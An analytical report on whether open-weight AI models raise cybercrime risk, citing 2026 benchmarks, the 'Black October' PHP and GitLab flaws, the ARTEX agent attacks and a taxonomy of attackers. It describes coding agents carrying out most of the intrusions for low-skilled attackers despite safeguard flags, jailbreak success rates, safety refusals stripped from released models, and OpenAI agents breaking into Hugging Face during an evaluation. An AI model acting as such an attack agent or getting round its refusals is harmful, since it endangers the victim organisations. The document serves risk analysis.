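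The objection works well against anyone who assumes that each flaw will lead to a disaster. CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) gives an example from a related debate about AI agents that attack without being told to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could build a network of hijacked machines able to take over the whole internet. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's NCSC, replied that the warning was not credible because it did not explain how the network would keep control of those machines or evade the police.

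It works less well against a model that continues the attack after finding the first flaw. AISI's cyber ranges test these later stages, and open-weight models now complete some of them. Criminals can already hire people to do the parts of the crime that software can't, such as turning cryptocurrency into spendable money.

### Practice that a computer can mark

Developers improve models partly by giving them huge numbers of problems and reinforcing whatever led to a correct answer. This works best when a computer can check the answers. In hacking it often can, by testing whether an attack crashed a program or retrieved a piece of hidden text. Propaganda is much harder to check because the real test is whether people change their minds, and checking a recipe for a pathogen would take weeks of laboratory work.

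Lambert guessed in April that a model could acquire most of the skill needed for hacking by becoming extremely good at programming, which it can learn from plenty of public material. He therefore expected open models to stay fairly close to closed ones in hacking even if they fell behind elsewhere. The lag measured since then is, if anything, longer in hacking than in general ability, but progress has been very fast. On ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco's summary of Anthropic's figures. Anthropic also set 100 tasks drawn from OSS-Fuzz, a project that tests open-source software for errors. GLM-5.2 never took full control of the target program, while GLM-5.3 did so in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%.

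Automatic marking improves only the skills that a computer can mark. A test can easily reward a model for reaching the last machine on a network, but rewarding it for going unnoticed by experienced staff is much harder, because that requires a realistic network with such staff working on it. A model trained mainly on problems a computer can mark may therefore be much better at getting in than at staying hidden.

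Defenders benefit from the same property, since a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real, which saves them a lot of work. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that the security team for PHP, a widely used programming language, had published 15 vulnerabilities since 1 July and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The team now uses AI tools to test reports and group those with a common cause, though a person still makes each decision.

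### Reach and profit

Most organisations keep something connected to the internet, so an attacker can try thousands of them without leaving home or buying any materials. But not every flaw in an organisation's software exposes it to attack. *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (Elze, 2026), written for the security firm TrustedSec, points out that many flaws are useful only to somebody who is already on the machine or has got past the email filter and the login checks. An attacker can use only the flaws he can reach with the effort and money he is willing to spend, so a model that finds ten thousand flaws has found far fewer ways in.

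Elze thinks the danger is that attackers will pick out and exploit the reachable flaws faster. He expects this to also help intruders who have already got in by an ordinary route, since a flaw that is useless from outside may give them administrator rights once inside.

Hacking also pays, and criminals already have a market for stolen access and rented malware, while no comparable market exists for epidemics. The prospect of money gives attackers a reason to keep trying after a model fails and to spend some of the proceeds on better equipment.

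This premise can also be used against the argument, because crime was profitable before any model could hack. Elze says the average ransomware crew needs access rather than elegance, and it can get access by buying a stolen password or using an old flaw the victim never fixed. If simple methods already work, a sophisticated new one adds little. Gangs seem to be short of people who can finish an attack. A model that only finds new flaws would not relieve that shortage, but one that can work through a network from start to finish might.

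### Metasploit and the exploit kits

People with little skill have had powerful attack tools for a long time. Metasploit is a freely available collection of ready-made exploits that security professionals use to test their own networks, and criminals can use it too. Elze recalls when it included working attacks on web browsers. Criminals could later rent exploit kits such as Blackhole and Angler by the week or month. Customers had to steer enough web traffic towards the exploits but didn't need to understand them.

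Each of these tools caused alarm, and in Elze's account each lost its effectiveness when software makers changed the design of what it attacked. Browsers dropped the Java and Flash plug-ins that the kits relied on. Operating systems began to ship with firewalls switched on and with protections that made memory errors harder to exploit. Similarly, criminals stole card numbers from the tills of Target, Home Depot and other retailers until chip cards and better encryption made the stolen data much less useful. Elze expects that attackers will likewise do well with AI for a while and then have to move on.

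This history is the best reason to doubt that open-weight models will cause a lasting catastrophe. It's less reassuring about the next few years, because the redesigns Elze describes were slow and the thefts continued in the meantime. Models also differ from earlier tools like Metasploit. Each Metasploit exploit targets a particular flaw, so it stops working on patched machines. A skilled person then has to write the next one, whereas a capable model can write it itself and change its approach when something fails. Blanco reports that in Anthropic's tests, an exploit for one publicly known vulnerability cost $20.40 with GLM-5.3.

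A better comparison for an open model might be a competent exploit writer who works for almost nothing and whom anyone can copy. Even so, the baseline should include Metasploit and similar tools, closed models whose safeguards attackers have evaded, and older open models. The marginal risk of a new open model is only what attackers can do with it that they could not do with these.

### Copies that nobody can recall

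A developer can't withdraw an open model after seeing how people use it. The same problem arose with ARTEX, an agent framework. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) reports that a Chinese developer published ARTEX in July 2026 as a tool for testing networks. Traces of it turned up in attacks on South Korean banks in September and on Japanese companies in October. The developer stopped publishing the code on 8 October, but by then other people had made more than 12,000 copies on GitHub, the site that hosted it.

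ARTEX is a framework, not a model, but both spread as files in the same way. Safeguards built into a published model do little to change this. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple methods, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The tests measured whether the model would cooperate and did not involve real attacks. Blanco adds that, according to Anthropic, within days of GLM-5.3's release outside developers published versions with the refusals removed.

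The hacking toolkit Metasploit can't be recalled either, so permanence alone doesn't make models special. A stronger reply is that defenders can repair the software being attacked. When a software maker fixes a flaw, every user can get the fix almost immediately and at almost no cost. By contrast, a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months to develop, and someone has to manufacture every dose. In principle, defenders can use the same ability that finds flaws for attackers to find and fix them until few worth exploiting remain.

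Repairs are slower and less certain in practice. PHP's developers saw the first signs of one serious flaw in 2024. They designed several fixes, but some would have broken existing programs and others would have made servers easier to knock offline or required changes to many third-party extensions. Nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server, so the work repeatedly stalled. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a structural failure. Even a finished fix protects only those who install it.

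### What defenders gain from open models

Defenders can download open models too. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI, a closed developer, broke into the model repository Hugging Face during a security evaluation. It was one of the most notable AI intrusions of the year. Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to contain the attack.

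Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* makes the general case that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving both the same kinds of abilities. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it hosts such models, but the argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

Publishing a model may favour attackers even if it is equally useful to attackers and defenders, because attackers are more likely to gain access they didn't have before. A large software company can already pay for the best closed models, so an open release adds little to its defences. A criminal whose account Anthropic would close gains more.

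The balance is different for defenders whom the closed developers do not give access to their models. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and Lambert objected in April that the security of essential systems around the world should not depend on one private company. Some poorly funded projects did get help. The PHP Foundation, for example, scanned PHP with Claude Mythos through Alpha-Omega, a group that supports open-source security. But a small hospital or a town council was unlikely to be chosen as a partner. An open model may be the only strong one such organisations can run on confidential systems, though they may lack staff who can use it.

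### Whether an open Mythos would have been "fine"

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and wrote that abilities like the model's would soon spread, with consequences for economies, public safety and national security that could be severe. Two days later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", because the model would give attackers unknown flaws in essentially all software. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said on 10 April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

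Lambert answered these warnings on 6 October. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that anyone had been able to download it for more than a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". There would have been more incidents, but they would have looked like existing trouble speeding up rather than a new kind of danger. The warnings amounted to a testable prediction, which he expected to fail.

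GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of that claim because it arrived about five months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners spent those months using Mythos Preview to find flaws. A quiet September could mean that the danger was always small or that the delay worked. An open release in April would have given attackers and defenders the model on the same day.

A month is also little time to judge by. Nevada took about three months to discover the intruder in its network, and a victim who finds an intruder may never learn which tools he used. Blanco notes that Lambert himself said the real answer would take years.

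Lambert partly retreated on 30 October, after a run of severe vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". He largely stood by what he had written, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. He described it as a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also thought he should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had discussed the danger soberly. He still believed that people are good at muddling through, but he now said there is a fine line between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down.

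The disagreement is therefore narrower than the slogans suggest. Lambert's "fine" allows for a clear rise in attacks, and Anthropic warned that the effects *could* be severe. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* takes a similar view, despite much greater worry about AI in general. It predicts that criminals with open models will cause billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't think society has to head off this danger before it appears. Hacking victims would be visible from the start, whereas a superintelligent AI planning a takeover would try to give no warning until it was ready.

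That argument is persuasive for future models, because governments and developers can stop the next release if damage rises. It's weaker for models already published, because nobody can take them back by the time the damage becomes visible.

Billions of dollars in added damage would also be hard to detect. An extra $10 billion would raise Saxe's rough estimate of the yearly damage from cybercrime by only 1% or 2%, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate. So the harm that Astral Codex Ten expects could occur in full without showing up in the totals, and people who had predicted a catastrophe could think the figures supported them, as could people who had predicted no harm.

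### What happened in October 2026

A disclosure is an announcement that a flaw exists, usually with a fix. An attack is an attempt to use a flaw or a stolen password, and it may fail. Losses are what victims suffer when an attack succeeds. There were a great many disclosures in October, fewer confirmed attacks, and little clear evidence of losses from the disclosed flaws. News coverage of Black October often confused the three.

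*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), a software developer's account of one week, lists eight separate problems of quite different kinds. One involved flaws in Linux that became public because somebody posted them in the wrong group chat.

The most serious was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, which runs on about 70% of websites. Under the right conditions, an attacker without an account could run code on a server. Calif, a security firm, began examining PHP on 30 July under an OpenAI programme to improve open-source software. On 11 August it reported a way to take over servers, which stemmed from the problem PHP's developers had noticed in 2024. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and Wiz, another security firm, sent its own report on 24 August.

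PHP's developers prepared a fix with the big hosting companies and kept it secret until 20 October, when the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. They released the patches the next day. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, had expected mass break-ins, but none followed at first. He credits the secrecy and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, but warns that many servers remained unpatched. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP patched seven more critical flaws in November, including one that the first repair had only partly fixed.

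GitLab, which companies use to store and manage their code, also had a flaw that month. It received the highest possible severity score and affected self-managed releases going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026).

Attackers exploited some of these flaws quickly. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP four days before the patches came out. Whittaker infers that highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux's GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes an attempt on Alpine Linux, a project that maintains a version of Linux. The project rebuilt its server and found that updating GitLab alone had not removed the flaw.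 Attackers exploited an earlier GitLab flaw, from September, one day after its disclosure (Arghire, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, 2026).

The largest attack with a documented AI component did not depend on any of these flaws. Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX to compromise ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the campaign reached more than 2,250 organisations' accounts in Microsoft's cloud, at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. Most of the attempts failed. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group still obtained privileged access at many organisations, in some cases less than three hours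 after first targeting them.

People were still involved. *AI, Scripts, Operator*, a study of the same attack by the security firm Huntress, finds that the records are consistent with a human operator steering scripted tools. By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) had named six groups that had used the framework, mostly to speed up work they already did.

Losses are the hardest to determine. At the end of October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert warns against reading much into this, because thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help. He also cites a report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. That strain is a real harm, though part of it came from rushing to install patches rather than from cleaning up after attackers.

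### The evidence about open-weight models

None of this shows that open-weight models caused Black October. Companies with access to the best closed models found the PHP flaws or confirmed how serious they were. The AI tools that the PHP Foundation names, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red, are also closed. The ARTEX framework was open, but its use in an attack doesn't show whether the attacker connected it to an open or a closed model. According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 as of 6 October.

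The PHP case still helps show what open models could do. Two organisations reported the same underlying problem on the same day, after it had been only partly understood for about two years. If separate teams with capable tools can find the same flaw at almost the same time, an attacker with a comparable model might find it too. Amazon's record of an early attempt shows that somebody had the details before the patches. This suggests a danger, but it is not evidence that an open-weight model has already caused the harm.

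Lambert also argues that most AI-assisted attacks in public reports involved closed models. He is probably right about the reports, but they would lean towards closed models even if criminals used both kinds equally, because only developers of closed models have records of misuse to publish. When an attacker runs a model himself, investigators would have to recover his computer or find traces in the victim's network to identify the model.

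Even given the difference in visibility, missing evidence doesn't prove that there are hidden attacks. If open models are adding much to crime, other signs should appear: more victims among organisations that attackers used to consider not worth the effort, suspects whose attacks far exceed their skills, or models and their logs on the computers that police seize. A steady number of victims over several years would support Lambert, provided defences had not improved enough to hide an increase in attacks.

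## Who the attackers are and what each gains

Open-weight models could change who is able to cause damage by hacking, even if they add little to the total. A model helps an attacker most when it supplies what the attacker lacks, which is different for a ransomware gang, a small country's intelligence service and a teenager.

### Six groups of attackers

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, classifies attackers for developers who are deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The work began as a master's project at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The classification has six attributes: skill with AI models, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure has four levels and each of the others has five, which makes 12,500 possible profiles. Most levels have fairly concrete boundaries. For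 example, the money levels are divided at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million, and the time levels run from less than a day to more than six months.

One of Zhang's sample profiles describes a group of five criminals who have an informal leader and between $50,000 and $1 million. They can build tools around a model but know little about the systems they want to attack, and they expect results within a week. Zhang concludes that a developer worried about such a group should test whether its model speeds up research on a target. That test would be much less useful for judging the danger from people who already know the target well.

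Developers are often vaguer than this. Zhang compared the published safety policies of twelve companies and found unexplained terms such as "low-skilled actor". Magic was an exception and described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing. Large open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had published very little about the attackers they had in mind, even though, unlike developers of closed models, they can't correct a mistake after release.

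All six attributes measure what an attacker can do. Zhang leaves out the attacker's aims and the punishment he could face if identified. That is sensible for designing a test, because motives don't change which tasks a model can complete, but judging whether punishment deters anyone requires both. A military hacker and a ransomware affiliate may have the same skills and budget, but the military hacker works on his government's orders, while the affiliate could go to prison. Adding aims and exposure to punishment, and merging profiles that behave alike, gives six groups.

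| Group | Usual aim | Skill | Money | Exposure to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state programmes | Spying, preparing for war | Very high | Far above $10 million | Low for individuals at home |
| Weaker state programmes | Spying, pressure on rivals and dissidents | Uneven | $1 million or more | Low for individuals at home |
| Private contractors for states | Fees | Medium to high | Varies widely | Low while the state needs them |
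| Organised criminals | Profit | Varies by role | $50,000 to $10 million | Depends on where they live |
| Lone low-skilled attackers | Profit, status, curiosity | Low | Often under $1,000 | High once someone identifies them |
| Terrorist and ideological groups | Fear, political damage | Usually low | Usually under $50,000 | High, but some accept it |

The sums are approximate. Zhang puts the campaigns of Conti, a large ransomware gang, at $1 million to $10 million, while a small crew needs far less. Exposure means the attacker's actual risk of punishment, which may differ from the risk the attacker perceives.

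### State programmes

The strongest state programmes already have skilled people, money and a supply of unknown software flaws. Saxe told ChinaTalk that the US has put more than $10 billion into cyber warfare and that small specialist firms find flaws for its agencies. He also said that such programmes run large operations with few people. He guessed that Operation Aurora, in which Chinese hackers broke into Google and other American targets, took perhaps dozens of people. If labour doesn't limit these operations, AI agents that replace it won't add much. Many operations also have to wait for an official to approve the target, which faster hacking wouldn't change.

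Weaker hacking programmes are short of capable operators and unknown flaws. Saxe thinks they may gain more than the strongest ones, because they could use agents instead of spending a decade training people. He extends the argument to armed groups that have never had a hacking programme and gives Hezbollah as an example, though he admits he doesn't know whether it already had one. The argument is plausible, but Saxe reasons from what each programme lacks and gives no example of a weak one that has improved this way.

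Saxe himself raises the serious objection that a rich state could retrain an open-weight model for attack instead of using it as released. He can imagine a government spending $100 million or $1 billion on this, and he said that if he worked at the US National Security Agency he would want to do it with GLM-5.3. He compared it to Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, for which, as he recalls, the two countries tested their software on real centrifuges.

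Besides funding retraining, a leading programme could build realistic copies of its targets and pay experienced defenders to watch them. That would give the model practice in staying hidden, which automatic marking can't easily provide. Saxe says models can now carry out a whole attack but not very stealthily, so a state's money may make the most difference in improving stealth.

The strongest states could gain a great deal, as the objection shows, but weaker ones wouldn't necessarily gain less. By Zhang's figures, large-scale retraining of an open model for misuse costs between $1 million and $10 million, which many governments can afford. Leading states might become better at getting into well-defended networks while more countries become able to attack ordinary ones.

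States can use closed models for some of their hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes spies with apparent links to the Russian state who used Claude, and in 2025 Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using it too. But a closed model's developer can see a spy's targets and close the account. Open weights therefore give a leading state secrecy and the freedom to retrain the model. A weaker state with no AI company of its own may need open weights more, since it has no alternative when a foreign developer refuses to serve it.

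### Contractors

Private contractors sell states unknown flaws, malware or finished break-ins, and what they can sell depends mainly on the time of a few skilled people. A model relieves this shortage of skilled labor, but it could also hurt their business, because a government that can find flaws by paying for computing has less reason to buy them. Saxe expects the market for flaws to change a great deal. Contractors with good access to targets, or with staff who know an unusual system, would probably do better than those that mainly sell common exploits.

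Whether contractors need open weights depends on who they work for. A company that helps an allied government may be able to get a closed developer's approval, but one that attacks the developer's own country would reveal its client's plans to a foreign business with every request.

### The attacker in Addis Ababa

A beginner lacks almost everything the other groups have. *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (Help Net Security, June 2026) described how much of this a closed model could supply. OALABS, a security research group, had recovered more than 1,000 sessions in which one attacker worked with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The sessions show that the attacker broke into at least 14 companies.

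The attacker often typed only a vague instruction. The agent then looked for exposed services, identified likely flaws, wrote exploits, checked that they worked and collected data. Claude did nearly all of the hacking, and after each successful break-in it wrote a report estimating what the stolen data might be worth. The safeguards did little to slow him. Claude flagged nine policy violations across all those sessions and Codex flagged one, and in most cases he got the work done anyway.

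He was much worse at hiding. He ran the agents on someone else's server, and its owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded his entire working folder and gave it to the researchers. The folder contained full logs, including a session in which he had asked Claude to help with his CV. The CV gave his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. He also confirmed his home internet address to the agent while checking whether someone had hacked one of his own machines. From this and other evidence, the researchers believe he is a young man living in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia.

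The logs contain no evidence that he made any money. Claude made up for his lack of technical skill and eventually gave him a list of options that included extortion and selling the data, but he would still have needed a victim willing to pay or a buyer who trusted him.

Uren argues that he could now automate his attacks to the same degree with an open-weight model such as Qwen 3.6, run on his own computer. He used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and AISI has since found that DeepSeek V4-Pro performs about as well as Opus 4.5 on single hacking tasks. That supports Uren's general point, although V4-Pro is far too large for an ordinary home computer.

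An open model would have spared him the refusals and the risk of a ban, but it would not have protected him from his other mistakes. The logs that exposed him were on the server where he ran the agents, and an agent framework can leave similar logs whichever model it uses. An open model might also have cost him more. Other people were probably paying for his attacks, since the copy of Claude Code he was using had belonged to a software developer and his folder held other stolen copies. To run a strong open model, he would have had to rent or hijack suitable hardware.

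Another lone attacker did even more damage. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that he also used closed models to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Such cases get attention because the attacker succeeded, so they don't show how well most beginners do.

### How much skill still matters

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, uses a wider sample. Talos collected AI session records that attackers had left on exposed machines and concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what he could achieve with a model.

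One of the weaker attackers wanted a tool to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. He seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic. A model wrote a basic version of the tool, but he didn't understand the code and couldn't fix it without more help, which the model increasingly refused to give.

A French-speaking attacker, whom Talos rated a novice to intermediate programmer but a competent operator, did better. With a model's help, he turned public research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and access keys. He had a list of 9,180 machines to try, and the recovered files contained data from 54 of them. He already knew how to run a large operation but needed help writing the software.

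At the most advanced end, Talos found a framework called Hephaestus that could carry out an attack with no human action, from first surveying the target to gaining lasting access. Its operators compromised several victims, mostly in South-East Asia.

These results are evidence against the idea that models make skill irrelevant. They are weaker evidence about who gains most, because the records show what each attacker achieved with a model, not what they would have achieved without one. A skilled team may have been able to get most of an impressive result anyway. The beginner with the televisions probably couldn't have written any tool without a model, so he may have gained more, even though his tool was faulty.

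### Organised criminals

Gangs need victims who are willing to pay and people who can finish an attack. AI may ease the shortage of those people. Saxe's rough mental model is that coding agents have made software engineers perhaps three times as productive, so criminals might become three times as productive at breaking into networks. He suggested that policymakers prepare for three possibilities: cybercrime doesn't change, it gets somewhat worse, or attackers suddenly have large numbers of agents that greatly expand their business.

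Tripling the speed of break-ins would not triple a gang's income. Suppose that break-ins take up a share f of the gang's work and that the rest goes no faster. Its total output then grows by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/3)

Output rises by 50% if break-ins are half of the work, and slightly more than doubles if they are four fifths of it. The gang could hire more negotiators and money launderers, but it also needs victims who pay, and most of the ransomware victims in Verizon's records paid nothing. If the same share of victims paid, more break-ins would still bring in more money, so the shortage of paying victims limits a gang's growth but doesn't stop it.

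Saxe also sees no reason why a ransomware gang in Belarus should adopt AI faster than the consulting firm Deloitte, since both are businesses with habits and staff. Slow adoption would explain why researchers have so far found only small added losses from AI in crime. But losses would also be small in the first few years if AI helped criminals only a little, so this doesn't prove that large losses are coming.

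Some criminals have already started using AI in their attacks. Anthropic found several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys. Another broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. He then copied sign-in tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

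The division of labour in ransomware could also speed up adoption. A ransomware service that built a good agent into its tools would give it to every affiliate at once, including those who would never have set one up themselves.

### UAT-10147

Talos's account of another group, UAT-10147, shows what a model adds to a criminal business that already works. The Chinese-speaking group steals data and manipulates search results for profit. CyberInsider reports that Talos discovered it in early 2026, when a hacked machine contacted one of the group's servers. Like the man in Addis Ababa, the group had been careless, leaving a folder on that server open to anyone. The folder held malware, scripts and a list of about 170,000 web addresses, including those of government agencies, universities and gaming companies in several countries. These were targets, and the list doesn't show how many the group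 broke into.

UAT-10147 usually gets into systems through known flaws and uses AI heavily once it is inside. Investigators found two AI security tools, PentestGPT and DeepAudit, along with AI-written guides and scripts for checking exploits, solving problems and installing malware. One guide contained details from a real break-in, which suggests that the group used it in attacks. The group's own malware, SPECTRE, runs on Windows and Linux and can interfere with security software. Talos suspects that AI helped write part of the Linux version.

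Baccio emphasises in *Is cyber missing the marque* that this lets the group carry out complex attacks on a larger scale. Comparison with the Addis Ababa case suggests that much depends on what an attacker already has. Both attackers handed technical work to AI, but UAT-10147 also had its own malware, servers and a way to earn money from the machines it took over. The lone attacker had a folder of stolen data and no evident way to sell it.

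Neither CyberInsider nor Baccio names the model behind the group's tools, so the case doesn't show whether criminals need open weights. Other evidence suggests that many don't yet. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that, in Talos's wider research, attackers of all skill levels used mostly closed models. This is partly because Talos studied records left by programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini.

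Criminals can also use closed models through stolen access keys. Anthropic describes a trade in these keys, which let an attacker run a model at the owner's expense and make the requests look like the owner's. But the best closed models seem harder to reach. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's report involved Fable or Mythos, the company's strongest models. One Russian-speaking criminal, who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but none worked.

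Anthropic can only report misuse that it notices, and it has an interest in showing that its protections work. If the pattern is real, though, criminals have little need for open models that only match the closed ones they can already use, and would gain more from one that matched the closed models they can't get. Open models also help when a closed one refuses a request. Talos watched a Spanish-speaking attacker give up on a model that refused his requests and switch to an uncensored one. His agent later copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

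### Ideological attackers and terrorists

Hackers with a political aim often don't need to sell what they steal. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic found a French-speaking activist who was attacking European political parties, media and think tanks. He targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. He then combined the stolen data with older leaks in a search engine that let anyone look up, by name, people affiliated with a political movement. Anthropic says he built the whole platform alone. He ran the campaign for a month using stolen access keys to a closed model.

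His break-ins resemble those of the man in Addis Ababa, who also got into at least 14 organisations, but the activist did much more with the data he took. He wanted to publish it, so he did not need a buyer or a victim who would pay. A model that supplies technical skill and labour can therefore be enough for an activist even where a thief using it would make no money.

Terrorists usually want to kill people or frighten the public, and stolen data does little to help them do either. They could probably afford to hack. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful test attacks cost $42 each, so $50,000 would pay for almost 1,200 runs at that price. Terrorists are also short of skilled hackers, and a model could help make up for that shortage.

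Turning a break-in into lasting physical harm is much harder. Saxe cites a Russian attack on Ukraine's power grid that cut power to a couple of hundred thousand people for about four hours, until operators restored it by hand. If a leading state achieved only that, a small group with a downloaded model would probably struggle to do more. Saxe thinks AI agents might one day let an attacker do the same in a hundred places at once, but he was imagining an attack that accompanied a military invasion.

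A terrorist group has good reasons to prefer an open-weight model. Intelligence services may already be looking for its members, and the developer of a closed model could report them to the authorities if it noticed their requests. Safeguards on closed models are also likely to be strictest for requests that mention violence.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has happened and look for what might have caused it. The study covers biological and chemical attacks as well as hacking, and notes that leading developers and government institutes treat all three as credible concerns.

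It ends with nine testable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios. Until the predictions are tested, they record only what the researchers expect and don't add to the evidence that terrorists have already gained from AI. The case of the French-speaking activist is evidence that a political attacker has gained from it, but he exposed people's private data and did not carry out a terrorist attack.

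### Which group gains most

Anthropic's cases show single operators doing work that used to require teams. They don't fully support its argument that AI has given states and criminals access to the same advanced abilities, leaving their aims as the main difference between them. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, and in those cases people still selected the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Talos's finding that skill still matters is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument.

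Which attackers gain most depends on how one measures the gain. Lone beginners probably improve most relative to what they could do before. The man in Addis Ababa apparently had limited skill, yet he carried out 14 break-ins. But such a gain may add little harm if the attacker can't sell what he steals.

Saxe argues that weaker states could gain a kind of power they have never had. The evidence for this is thin, because the state cases Anthropic describes involve Russia and China, which already had strong programmes. The leading states may gain the most in absolute terms if they spend heavily on retraining. Their targets would often be governments and armies, so the effect on ordinary companies could be small in peacetime.

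The best-supported view is that most of the added harm to ordinary organisations would come from criminals who already know how to run an attack but lack programmers or staff. The French-speaking operator in Talos's sample fits that description, as do many ransomware affiliates. They can use a model's output immediately because they already have targets, servers and a market. Small hospitals and local companies are most at risk from them. Saxe notes that a regional hospital network may have one or two IT staff to protect it, while a large bank has hundreds of security specialists.

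This answer is based on attackers who mostly used closed models. It would be stronger if open-weight models gave the same people abilities that closed developers now withhold, and weaker if running a good open model privately remained too expensive or awkward for small groups.

### The contractor who steals after hours

Suppose a contractor breaks into foreign networks for his government during the day and in the evening steals customer records to sell. He has the same skill in the evening but works without his colleagues or his employer's equipment, and he aims to profit from stolen records rather than earn a fee. His exposure to punishment may change even more, since the government that protects him during the day could prosecute him for the thefts, particularly if he robs its own citizens.

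He belongs to two of the six groups, so the groups describe operations better than they describe people. Zhang discusses an older scheme from the research organisation RAND that handles this well because it classifies efforts. Its five levels range from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions, and one person can take part in efforts at different levels.

A model would probably help the evening thief more with his thefts than with his day job, where he has a team and a supply of tools. Models seem to be most useful to people who have skill but no staff, and at home he knows enough to direct an agent and notice its mistakes but has nobody to share the work.

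The closest documented case is a group that Anthropic traced to the Chinese city of Changsha. Two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying to another for a job in offensive hacking. The group used Claude to scan foreign governments' networks and search for unknown flaws in security products, much as a state contractor might. It also took students' personal data from an education company and got into a retailer's systems. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but reports that the hands-on work focused on victims in China, which would be unusual for spies working for the Chinese state. Its account doesn't establish that the state employed the students or that they sold any data.

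They used a closed model, so Anthropic could work out what they were studying and which job one of them wanted, and it banned their accounts. A contractor who also hacked for his own profit would have to hide this from his employer and the model's developer. Running an open-weight model on his own computer would keep his requests from both, but it would not hide his connections to the victims' networks or his dealings with whoever bought the data.

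## Identifying an attacker who uses public tools

Punishing an attacker requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out the attack. How much must be established depends on the response. To block an intruder, a company needs only the address of the machine he is using. A government considering sanctions needs to know which state he works for, and a prosecutor needs a named person and evidence that will persuade a court.

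### From noticing an attack to proving who did it

Victims often detect an attack but cannot identify the attacker. Nevada discovered a ransomware attack on its systems in August 2025 and still could not name the attacker that November.

Investigators usually begin by tracing the machines used in the attack. The victim's records may show which addresses the intruder connected from and where he sent the stolen data. But those addresses tend to belong to servers he has rented or hijacked, often in a country unconnected to him, and investigators may be unable to trace him further.

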